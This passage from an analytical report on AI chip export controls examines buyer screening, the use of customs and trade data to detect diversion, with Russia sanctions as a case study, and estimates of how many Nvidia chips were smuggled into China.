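| Sellers recognise nine in ten and check the rest | 23% |
| Sellers recognise all of them | 20% |

The calculation counts buyers, but governments care about how many chips are diverted. If the 16 diverters caught on the first try wanted ten servers each and the four who passed wanted 500 each, the check would stop 80% of diverters but only 7% of the servers they wanted. Large orders usually receive more scrutiny, which should help, but Megaspeed and the false customer in the Super Micro case were very large buyers.

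On these assumptions, the second premise is weak for sellers who work alone, but much stronger if they can recognise a buyer whom someone else has refused. A diverter can easily get a new company name but may reuse a director, telephone number, bank account, freight company or data centre. Sellers who compared these details would be more likely to connect the new company with the old one.

### Sharing refusals

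Pooling refusals would also spread mistakes. When sellers decide independently, an honest company wrongly refused by one can usually buy from another. In the example, only about one of the 980 honest buyers would fail three checks in a row. If every seller copied the first refusal, all 98 wrongly flagged companies would be shut out. Sellers would do better to share the facts behind a refusal, such as an address where nobody had heard of the buyer, and to let the company correct them.

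US law requires banks to report suspicious activity to the government, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations presented their duties as a model for chipmakers. Banks can also share information about suspected wrongdoing with one another. Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for cloud companies, so that a customer cannot avoid a limit on computing power by splitting its work among several providers. The same reasoning applies to a buyer who splits an order among resellers. But because sellers compete with one another, an agreement not to serve particular customers could raise antitrust problems, so they would probably need explicit legal permission.

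BIS sends "red flag" letters to warn a company that one of its customers may have re-exported goods illegally, and "supplier list" letters to name suspicious firms that are not on its public lists. BIS chooses which companies receive these letters, and it can only warn them about what it has already discovered. If sellers routinely reported refused orders, BIS could warn other sellers before the rejected buyer reached them.

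Delays can be long without such reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026. Nvidia may have warned its own partners in the meantime, but a broker of used servers who searched the list during those 17 months would not have found Megaspeed.

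## What customs data show about intermediaries

Diversion that gets past the seller may still show up in customs records, which list what enters and leaves a country, its value and its stated origin or destination. Governments publish the totals, and for some countries commercial firms sell details of individual shipments. These records offer a way to test the fourth premise, that somebody notices diversion when it happens. The American prosecutions took 18 to 29 months to surface, and customs records might reveal a scheme sooner. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on goods that reached Russia after February 2022.

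### Three ways to read trade records

The simplest method compares a third country's trade before and after a ban. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* reports that global exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus grew more after Russia's invasion of Ukraine than local demand could conceivably explain, but acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial. Imports can rise for many reasons, so more careful studies add comparison groups.

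*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses monthly data on EU and UK exports from 2017 to 2023. It compares trade before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods with other goods, and exports to Russia's neighbours with exports to the rest of the world. Suppose exports of a sanctioned bearing to Kyrgyzstan double while exports of unsanctioned furniture there grow by half, and both grow at the same rate elsewhere. Bearing exports to Kyrgyzstan have then risen by a third relative to furniture exports (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). Neither a general boom in Kyrgyzstan nor a worldwide rise in demand for bearings would explain the difference. In the actual data, exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 25% to 45% relative to other goods by this measure. That may understate the diversion, because many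 Western firms also stopped selling unsanctioned goods to Russia, and traders may have rerouted those too.

Mirror statistics compare two countries' records of the same trade. Suppose that Germany records $10 million of bearings exported to Kyrgyzstan in a year, while Kyrgyz customs records only $4 million of bearings from Germany. The importer's figure should be slightly higher than the exporter's, because it usually includes freight and insurance. If those cost 5%, Kyrgyzstan should have recorded $10.5 million, and the gap is $6.5 million. Some or all of it may have nothing to do with diversion:

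- **Timing.** Bearings that leave Germany in December may arrive in January and count towards the next year.
- **Classification.** A Kyrgyz officer may record the bearings as machine parts.
- **A new buyer.** The importer may sell a consignment to a customer in Kazakhstan while it is still on the road.
- **Incomplete records.** Some countries publish late, or leave out goods that enter a free-trade zone.
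- **Tax evasion.** An importer may understate the value to pay less duty, which is illegal but does not send the goods anywhere else.

Even if the usual errors explain $2.5 million of the gap, $4 million of bearings may have stayed in Russia. The two totals don't show which lorries, sellers or buyers were involved. Researchers therefore look for a sudden change in the ratio between the records. If Kyrgyzstan used to record imports worth 105% of the exports Germany recorded, and now records 40%, the usual errors are a poor explanation for the drop because they existed before it.

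Shipment-level records give much more detail. A typical entry lists the product, value, weight, seller and buyer, and sometimes the brand. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russian import records for 2022 contain about 12 million entries from more than 74,000 importing companies. An investigator can use such records to find a particular trader, but only if the importer declared the goods more or less truthfully. Sifting them also takes a lot of work. The Institute for Science and International Security reviewed more than 295,000 records covering just 20 months for *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia*, its study of integrated circuits and other top-priority electronics that Chinese companies sent to Russia.

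### Goods that never reached Central Asia

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods from Europe can reach them overland through Russian territory. From 2017 to 2021, the three countries recorded about as much in imports from Europe as European countries recorded in exports to them. In 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. In each of those two years, more than $2 billion of goods that European countries had recorded as exports were missing from the three countries' import records. For one category of engine parts, the ratio fell from 95% to 17% in one year.

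Chupilkin and colleagues call this trade "lost in transit" and estimate that it made up about half of the abnormal exports to the three countries. The lorries may never have gone to Central Asia. The same test on the EU's trade with India, which has no border with the customs union, showed no such loss, so a general decline in record-keeping is unlikely to be the cause.

The extra trade through the three countries replaced less than 10% of the direct exports that Russia lost, but the share was far higher for a few products. Laptop exports to the three countries, for example, rose by more than direct laptop exports to Russia fell. A ban can therefore look effective overall while traders reroute almost all of one product.

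### How much reached Russia

Most chips reached Russia through Hong Kong and mainland China. Nikkei Asia reported in 2023 that these shipments rose from $51 million in 2021 to about $570 million in 2022, figures that CNAS later cited. It used Russian customs records from Export Genius, an Indian data firm, and counted only transactions worth at least $100,000. Small traders handled most of the 1,774 such transactions in 2022, according to Re: Russia (2023), an online analysis project. The average transaction was about $320,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

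Direct sales from Europe collapsed in the same year, so this does not mean that Russia received eleven times as many chips. The figures also depend on which records are used. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites another analysis of Russian customs data, by the Free Russia Foundation, in which semiconductor imports from China rose from $200 million to well over $500 million.

To measure the net effect, researchers have to add up all the routes. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), a KSE Institute study, does this for 45 categories of "battlefield goods", which Western governments consider especially important for Russian weapons. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) matches Russian customs records with the sanctions lists of 35 countries, covering about 6,000 detailed product codes. The Russian records available to outsiders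 have been incomplete since 2023, so the KSE Institute's newer quarterly study, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, April 2026), relies on what Russia's trading partners report exporting. "CHP" stands for "common high priority", the current name for the battlefield goods.

| Study | Records | Russia's total imports of the controlled goods |
|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian shipment records to October 2023 | Fell by 46% at first, then recovered to 10% below the earlier level |
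| Egorov and colleagues | Russian shipment records to December 2023 | Fell by 27% relative to other goods |
| Risinger and colleagues | Trading partners' reported exports to October 2025 | Fell by more than half for an extended period |

The 10% figure is probably a little too low. It is based on average imports of $932 million a month in 2023, which would make $9.3 billion over ten months, but the total in the same study is $8.77 billion. The smaller total implies a fall of about 16%.

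Underreporting by exporters probably explains much of the wide gap remaining between the KSE Institute's two estimates. Russian records show $2.06 billion of semiconductor imports in the first ten months of 2023, or more than $200 million a month. In the exporters' records, Hong Kong became the largest source of integrated circuits, yet its sales barely replaced the $20 million or so a month that had come from the Netherlands before the war. Semiconductors and integrated circuits are not identical categories, but they are close enough to suggest that exporters leave out a great deal. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts, and name China and Hong Kong as two likely sources of the difference. The United Arab Emirates, another important route, publishes no product-level figures.

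The averages also don't show that imports of the goods that mattered most to the Russian army, the critical components that go directly into weapons, did not fall. Egorov and colleagues found that the revenue of Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports fell by 14%, which is strong evidence that the sanctions hurt ordinary industry.

Physical evidence is consistent with the customs data. For *Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, inspected captured and fired Russian equipment. They found at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 weapons, according to Shephard Media's *Russian weapons riddled with Western electronic components, RUSI finds*. By January 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had catalogued almost 2,800 foreign parts, 72% of them from companies based in the United States.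 A part found in a missile must have reached Russia, but Russia may have bought it before the ban. Weapons also need far fewer chips than a large AI cluster, so Russia's success in supplying its missile factories does not show that a Chinese company could smuggle enough H200s to train a leading model.

### Traders and authorised distributors

Western companies largely stopped selling to Russia directly. In the first ten months of 2023, companies based in the sanctioning countries produced at least 43.9% of the battlefield goods Russia imported, by value. But firms located in those countries made only 9.7% of the final sales to Russia, and only 4.8% of the goods were shipped from there. Firms in Hong Kong and mainland China made more than two-thirds of the final sales.

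The trade was also spread among many sellers. The largest, Agu Information Technology of Hong Kong, sold $159 million of battlefield goods, less than 2% of the total. The top 15 sellers accounted for about 14%, so blocking all of them would have left most of the trade untouched. The producers included two server builders that also matter for AI chips, Dell (about $100 million) and Super Micro ($91 million). Bilousova and colleagues caution that such trade is not necessarily illegal, because the sanctions have many exemptions.

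*Decision to leave* tracks imports by brand, which identifies intermediaries better than tracking by country of manufacture. One American electronics brand had most of its products made in Asia and sold them to Russia through a trading company in Ireland. After March 2022 the Irish sales almost disappeared, and traders in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and elsewhere replaced them. Across Western brands, Chupilkin and colleagues found that routes never seen before carried 23% of imports by value between March 2022 and December 2023. Before the sanctions, a branded product typically had one main importer, but many new firms entered the business afterwards.

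For industrial goods and goods with both civilian and military uses, sales of Western brands through neutral countries replaced roughly a fifth of the direct trade Russia lost. Russia also switched from some Western products to Chinese and other brands. A Chinese AI company can likewise buy Huawei's chips instead of smuggled Nvidia ones, so a fall in smuggling could be due to better enforcement or better substitutes.

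Customs data are less useful for showing whether the makers' authorised distributors were involved. *In plain sight* (Byrne, Karlovskyi and Somerville, 2023) reports that many large chipmakers stopped selling to Russia and told their distributors to do the same. The RUSI researchers nevertheless found that Compel, a leading Russian distributor, had imported large volumes of Western microelectronics through Germany and Hong Kong since the invasion. A Russian customs record can show which Hong Kong firm sold the parts to Compel, but not necessarily who sold them to that firm. An authorised distributor may have made that earlier sale in good faith. Investigators need the companies' own records to find out, and the Senate staff who examined four chipmakers' records concluded that most diverted parts had passed through a distributor.

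### How quickly routes change

New routes through Russia's neighbours took about two to four months to set up. In February 2023 the EU banned dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) from crossing Russia on the way to other countries. Losses in transit then fell somewhat for those goods relative to others but did not stop. Chupilkin and colleagues think the ban made this kind of diversion riskier and more expensive.

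India's trade changed much faster. In 2023 it exported between $1 million and $10 million a month to Russia of one group of priority goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. The figure reached $69 million in June 2024. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face penalties for handling such trade. Exports rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues see this as an example of how effective American threats against foreign banks can be. However, the fall does not show that Russia went without the goods, because traders may have moved to another country.

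Other evidence suggests that banks make a difference. Traders in some goods usually rely on letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment and has to check the parties. Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours rose much less for products usually traded with these letters. Banks could play a similar role for AI servers, where one order may be worth tens of millions of dollars, though a buyer who pays in advance doesn't need a letter of credit.

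### What Russia paid

If enforcement means making diversion slow and expensive, prices should show whether it is working. Estimates of how much more Russia paid differ greatly, mainly because they compare different things. The Moscow Times (2025) reports a Bank of Finland study of controlled Chinese exports. *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), from the French research centre CEPII, covers Russian imports in general. The July edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) compares what Russia paid with what other buyers paid.

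| Goods | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Western-branded goods, 2022 and 2023 | Prices rose almost 20% more than for the same products under other brands | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Controlled goods from China, 2021 to 2024 | Prices rose by 87%, against 9% for similar goods sold to other countries | The Moscow Times |
| Strategic products | Prices rose by 122% | CEPII |
| Priority goods from China, 2025 | Russia paid about 300% more than China's other customers did | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
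| Priority goods from all suppliers, most of the war | Russia paid less than 50% more than the world price | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

A premium of 300% means four times the ordinary price. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme prices and combine different products. They make no claims about statistical significance.

Price rises can hide a fall in the volume of trade. The cost of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the volume fell by 13%, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China hikes prices for Russian military industry*. The dollar value alone would have suggested that trade was growing.

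High prices do not clearly show that enforcement is working. CEPII found that evasion did not explain the overall rise in Russia's import prices, which it attributed mostly to exporters taking larger margins. The premium Russia paid on Chinese goods was smallest for integrated circuits and for a group that includes wireless equipment. It was close to 300% for computer-controlled machine tools, where Russia has few alternatives to Chinese makers. One possible reason for the difference is that chip buyers can choose among many competing traders. Nvidia has little competition, but its resellers compete with one another, so smuggled AI servers could stay fairly cheap even if every sale were illegal.

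### Nvidia servers from Mumbai

Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) found that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The finding was based on shipment records from two trade-tracking firms, ImportGenius and NBD. The servers were worth about $300 million, or $270,000 each. The importers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC, according to an extract from the article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co exports Dell Technologies servers to Russia despite intl restrictions*. All 998 servers with available specifications contained H100s. If each held the usual eight chips, Russia received almost 8,000 H100s.

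Shreya was a real company that had started in Russia as a distributor of medicines in 1995. *NVIDIA AI Chips Are Ending Up in Russia via India* reports that it sold only about $22 million of medicines there between January 2022 and August 2024. Its monthly exports of servers were worth almost 90 times its monthly exports of medicines. The server exports were legal in India, which has not joined the sanctions, but American law also covers re-exports from India.

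Bloomberg published its findings in October 2024, about six months after the first of these shipments. That was much faster than the American prosecutions, even though the reporters had no power to search warehouses or question suspects. They could trace the shipments because the customs records listed the seller, the buyers and the server model, the PowerEdge XE9680. Neither the Indian exporter nor the Russian importers had much reason to disguise the goods from their own customs officers.

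The Treasury's warning to Indian banks may not fully explain the September fall in Indian exports. If customs officials counted the servers in the same group of priority goods, servers worth $300 million over five months could account for much of the sudden rise in exports, and the fall might be partly due to the end of one company's deliveries. Risinger and colleagues do not discuss servers in their account of India's trade, and their data do not identify individual companies.

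### Why China is harder to study

Most of the detailed studies of Russia use Russian import records, where importers could declare Western chips openly because Russian law allowed them in. No comparable public record exists of illegal chip imports into China. Chinese customs publishes totals by product and country, but these count falsely described servers in the wrong category and omit those hidden in lorries. Beijing now also restricts imports of the H200, which gives buyers a reason to hide the chips from both the Chinese and US governments.

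False customs descriptions seem to have mattered little in the Russian case. Chupilkin and colleagues checked whether exports had risen for unbanned products similar to banned ones, such as dental X-ray machines in place of industrial ones, and found no sign that such relabelling was important overall. Their test would not have detected the smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper, who declared Nvidia hardware as adapters, because adapters are not in a neighbouring category. AI chips are also better suited to false descriptions than most goods that went to Russia, because a small box can hold millions of dollars' worth.

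Even honest declarations may not distinguish AI servers from other computers. Countries share a system of six-digit product codes, and the code for data-processing units covers both AI servers and ordinary office servers. Suppose a country in one month imports 10,000 ordinary servers at $5,000 each and 100 AI servers at $300,000 each. The AI servers raise the average price from $5,000 to about $7,900. An analyst would notice the change but could not tell from the total whether the country had bought a few AI servers or many slightly better ordinary ones.

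Shipment records would help enforcement, especially if they included weight. A $300,000 server that weighs 130 kilograms costs about $2,300 per kilogram, far more than most computers. In the Russian records, more than 99% of entries gave a weight, while fewer than half gave a number of units. Customs officers could therefore search for computers with an unusually high value per kilogram, even when the importer left out the model. A diverter who knew about such a search could declare a lower value, but would have to explain why the invoice and payment were so much larger.

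Mirror statistics are less useful for the kind of diversion alleged in the Super Micro case. Suppose Taiwan records 1,000 servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia records all 1,000 arriving. A trader then repacks 400 of them and sends them to China as office equipment. The Taiwanese and Malaysian records match because the servers did reach Malaysia. Comparing Malaysian and Chinese records might reveal nothing either, since both would show office equipment. The method worked in Central Asia because so many goods never reached their declared destination.

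Comparing trade before and after export controls would produce too many suspects. The extra trade through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan stood out because their economies are small, and it was worth 8% to 11% of their annual output in 2022. Malaysia has a booming data-centre industry with good reasons to import AI servers. Even for Russia, Risinger and Hilgenstock could not separate evasion from ordinary trade in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or Turkey, which import far more of the same goods for legitimate use. Comparison groups are also hard to find for AI servers. Demand for them has grown so quickly everywhere that trade in ordinary computers is a poor guide to what would have happened without smuggling.

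Billing addresses do not reliably show where chips are shipped. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the quarter to July 2025, far more than the city-state could use. These are accounting figures, not customs records, and a company can be invoiced in Singapore for servers that go straight from Taiwan to Texas. *NVIDIA Q2 2026* states that customers had centralised their invoicing in Singapore, and that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States.

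The 22% was therefore not evidence of large-scale diversion through Singapore. But Nvidia's explanation does not rule out diversion, because an American customer may install its servers abroad or, like the property company in Florida, may be a front. The remaining fraction is also not trivial. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was about $47 billion, so 1% of the amount billed to Singapore could be as much as $100 million, enough for more than 300 servers. Nvidia later switched to its current headquarters-based figures and restated earlier years to match.

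The Russian records show a similar split between sellers and shipments. Hong Kong firms made 30.9% of the final sales of battlefield goods in 2023, but only 22.7% of the goods left from Hong Kong. Many of the goods these firms sold but didn't ship from Hong Kong probably went straight from mainland China. Investigators need the shipping address to find out where AI servers went and the invoice to find out who arranged the sale.

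Slow publication is another obstacle. When the April edition of the KSE Institute's study came out, Thailand's latest figures on its exports of priority goods to Russia were more than a year old, Vietnam's were more than two years old, and Malaysia's were incomplete. Thailand and Malaysia are among the five countries for which BIS tightened its chip rules in November 2026, so the data are poor for two of the countries officials most want to examine.

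The nearest equivalent to the Russian studies for AI servers in Southeast Asia is C4ADS's work on the importer of $4.6 billion of chips. That work added detail about a company already under suspicion, but it shows that a very large buyer can be visible in the region. Customs agencies in the importing countries could look for such buyers much sooner because they do not have to wait for published data. They could also add up a company's purchases from every seller, whereas a server builder normally sees only its own sales. If a company with 10 megawatts of data-centre space had imported enough servers to use 100 megawatts, customs officers could ask where the other servers were.

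## How many AI chips have been diverted

Nobody has a full count of the AI servers that sellers lost track of and that ended up in China, so the sixth premise, that too few chips get through to matter, can only be tested with estimates. The best current estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

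The estimate is in H100-equivalents because the chips differ so much in speed. A B200 performs about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and an A100 about a third as many. The number of physical chips is smaller, around 466,000. The estimate leaves out chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

Epoch AI averaged two estimates to reach the total. One starts from known cases of diversion outside China and has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other starts from the sellers inside China and gives 700,000.

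### Scaling up from known cases

Court documents and press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or could not be accounted for. Two companies make up almost 90% of that total: Company-1, the customer in the Super Micro case, with about 141,000, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000. The other cases, including Operation Gatekeeper and the Florida property company, add up to about 30,000.

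Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total before scaling it up to account for undiscovered schemes. A rough version of this calculation starts with three-quarters of Company-1's chips (the middle of Epoch AI's range), half of Megaspeed's, and all the rest, which comes to about 191,000. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's central guess at how accurate the reports are, leaves 153,000. If those are a quarter of all diverted chips, the total is about 610,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000.

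The table below repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Its rows use Epoch AI's range for the share of diversion that has come to light.

| Share discovered | None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | Half of them did | All of them did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

The estimate depends far more on the share of diverted chips that is discovered than on what Megaspeed did, and that share has the least evidence behind it of any input. Epoch AI argues that it should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Using a single rate for every kind of scheme is questionable, though. If investigators and reporters found half of the chips diverted by very large schemes but only a tenth of those diverted by small ones,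 the total would be about 500,000, close to the original estimate, but small schemes would account for nearly half of it instead of about a sixth.

The evidence on the two big cases has changed since April. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. If OBON's servers had stayed in Thailand, they would have taken up a large part of the country's data-centre capacity, which is only a few hundred megawatts, so most of them probably went elsewhere.

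The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the first column of the table applies, and the central figure falls by almost a third.

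The Information more recently reported, citing two unnamed people who know Alice Huang of Megaspeed, that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that some of these may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought. No court has tested the report's claims, but if they are accurate, a single network moved half as many chips as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

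### The CNAS forecast and its revision

Early forecasts of smuggling were much lower. In October 2023, when the known cases involved tens of chips, Grunewald and Fist's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. If Chinese buyers organised smuggling on a large scale, it expected thousands to tens of thousands a year, with a 50% chance of more than 12,500 in 2024.

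In June 2025 the same two researchers estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, eleven times their earlier midpoint. Their range was 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation covering two pathways, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results.

In the first, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries and pass them to vendors in China. CNAS assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. It based the number of vendors on a Wall Street Journal count of about 70 sellers who advertised openly, 25 of whom the reporters verified. The lower sales figure, about 200 chips a year, is the average CNAS derived from news reports. The upper figure reflects the larger orders some vendors described as regular.

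Multiplying vendors by monthly sales by twelve gives the annual total:

| Vendors | Chips per vendor per month | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (lowest) | 17 (lowest) | 7,800 |
| 70 (the newspaper's count) | 17 (average from news reports) | 14,000 |
| 75 (midpoint) | 130 (midpoint) | 117,000 |
| 150 (highest) | 1,000 (highest) | 1,800,000 |

The midpoints are geometric, which suits ranges this wide. In the range from 17 to 1,000, for example, the midpoint is 130, which is about eight times 17 and about an eighth of 1,000. Using these midpoints gives a result close to CNAS's median, while using the average from news reports gives only a tenth as much.

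The difference between 14,000 and 117,000 comes almost entirely from large orders that nobody has reported. The three biggest sales in the press reports CNAS collected were for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, a total of 9,200. To make up the difference, vendors would have needed about 43 more orders of 2,400 chips in a single year. That is quite possible, since sellers have good reason to keep such orders quiet, but it is an assumption. The number of vendors matters much less than sales per vendor, which account for about 90% of the variance in this pathway on a logarithmic scale.

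In the second pathway, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips directly from server builders or chip makers and divert some of them. CNAS assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. It capped each company's purchases at 100,000 because larger orders tend to attract press coverage. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are roughly three companies, 32,000 chips each and 63% diverted, for a total of about 63,000 diverted chips a year.

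CNAS gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first pathway on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that they used both. It left the remaining 5% for the possibility that its whole framework was wrong. CNAS favoured the first pathway because nearly all the press reports described small vendors. The biggest cases to emerge since then look more like the second pathway, with one buyer placing very large orders directly. CNAS probably gave too little weight to such buyers because reporters had not yet found them.

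### How much the estimates agree

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected CNAS's figure forward to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 90% range | 17,000 to 772,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
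| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's figures are higher in H100-equivalents mainly because it assumes the smuggled chips were newer. It thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

The medians are close, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI took the range of vendors and most of the range of sales per vendor from CNAS for its calculation of sales inside China. Epoch AI's changes for 2025 allowed for 20 to 200 vendors and, while the H20 was banned, sales of up to 40,000 chips a year per vendor. It also added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a vendor. If CNAS misjudged the typical vendor, all three of these estimates contain the same mistake. Only Epoch AI's separate calculation from known cases avoids it.

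### Advertisements, contracts and trade figures

Marketplace listings provide a rough check on whether totals in the hundreds of thousands are plausible. CNAS found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for separate cards. If each server listing had the average stock of 1,200 chips and each card listing the average of 400, the sellers would have held about 98,000 chips in December 2024. Most of that total is extrapolated, because sellers gave their stock on only one of the three sites, and not in every listing there. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

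Chinese companies have continued to advertise restricted Nvidia chips openly. In November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* described companies that offer the chips on their websites and in catalogues. Some claim they can send them on to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. An advertisement costs almost nothing to publish, so these offers are weak evidence of how many chips have been diverted. They suggest that the sellers have little fear of the Chinese authorities. Selling the chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI.

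Sales contracts are better evidence. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Financial Times, July 2025) drew on contracts and interviews with people who knew about the deals. It estimated that distributors in three Chinese provinces had sold more than $1 billion of B200s, H100s, H200s and other restricted chips in three months, while the H20 was banned. One seller accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. At that pace, a year's sales would be about 176,000 H100-equivalents, over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The reporters probably missed some sellers, but the H20 ban may have made those three months unusually busy.

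Trade figures give a rough check on smuggling through Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $300,000 to $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 to 85,000 chips. That is between a seventh and a fifth of the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled by all routes in those two years.

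The servers are missing from Malaysia's export records, whereas in Central Asia the goods were missing from the importers' records. This is probably because the Chinese buyer could declare the servers honestly to Chinese customs, but the Malaysian seller could not admit where they were going. Part of the gap may not come from false declarations, because China classifies imports by where they were made and so may attribute a Malaysian server to Malaysia even if it arrived through Hong Kong. Still, the comparison worked better than one would expect, given the general weakness of Chinese customs data.

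Chips traced through individual records make up only a tiny fraction of these totals. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $40,000 a chip, the shipments held about 335 chips. C4ADS also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. Together, these are fewer than one in a thousand of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly, and its search of Chinese procurement records covered about six months.

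### Nvidia's position

Nvidia used to deny that its chips were being diverted. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of diversion to China. In July the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had long insisted there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the company argued that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition". The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia was involved in the sales of smuggled chips or knew of them.

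The denial was already hard to defend, given the charges in Singapore and Nvidia's decision in June to stop selling to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang has since conceded to the Senate that smuggling happens. Nvidia still disputes individual cases, however, and Huang has said that it "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

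### What black-market prices reveal

A buyer in China usually pays more for a smuggled chip than the maker charges for a legal one. The difference, or premium, covers the smuggler's profit and costs, including the loss of any shipments the authorities seize. Suppose a smuggler buys five chips for $25,000 each and loses one to customs. The other four must sell for at least $31,250 each, a premium of 25%, to recover the cost of all five.

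The premium therefore sets a rough limit on what share of their chips smugglers are losing. If the premium is 25%, they cannot be losing more than one chip in five for long, and the true share is probably much lower because they also have to pay brokers and make a profit. This holds only if the smugglers bear the loss, and a buyer who pays in advance may bear it instead.

Three large orders from 2024 have a reported price. The original prices are those in Epoch AI's list of cases.

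| Order | Black-market price per chip | Original price per chip | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $52,000 | $25,000 | 106% |
| 2,400 H100s, for the appliance company | $50,000 | Not reported | Unknown |
| 4,800 chips | $48,000 | $37,500 | 28% |

All three buyers paid about $50,000 a chip. The two known premiums differ so much because the sellers had paid different prices, one of which may have included more of the server. If the seller of the 4,800 chips had also paid $25,000 for each, the premium would have been 92%.

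These orders fit Epoch AI's price estimate better than CNAS's. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that black-market prices may be one and a half to two times the maker's price, while CNAS found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in America. Both could be right if legal buyers in America were also paying middlemen well above the maker's price during the shortage. Later prices are harder to interpret. The universities that C4ADS identified paid about $30,000 a chip between July 2025 and January 2026, but the chips were part of much larger contracts, so the stated price may not reflect what they really cost.

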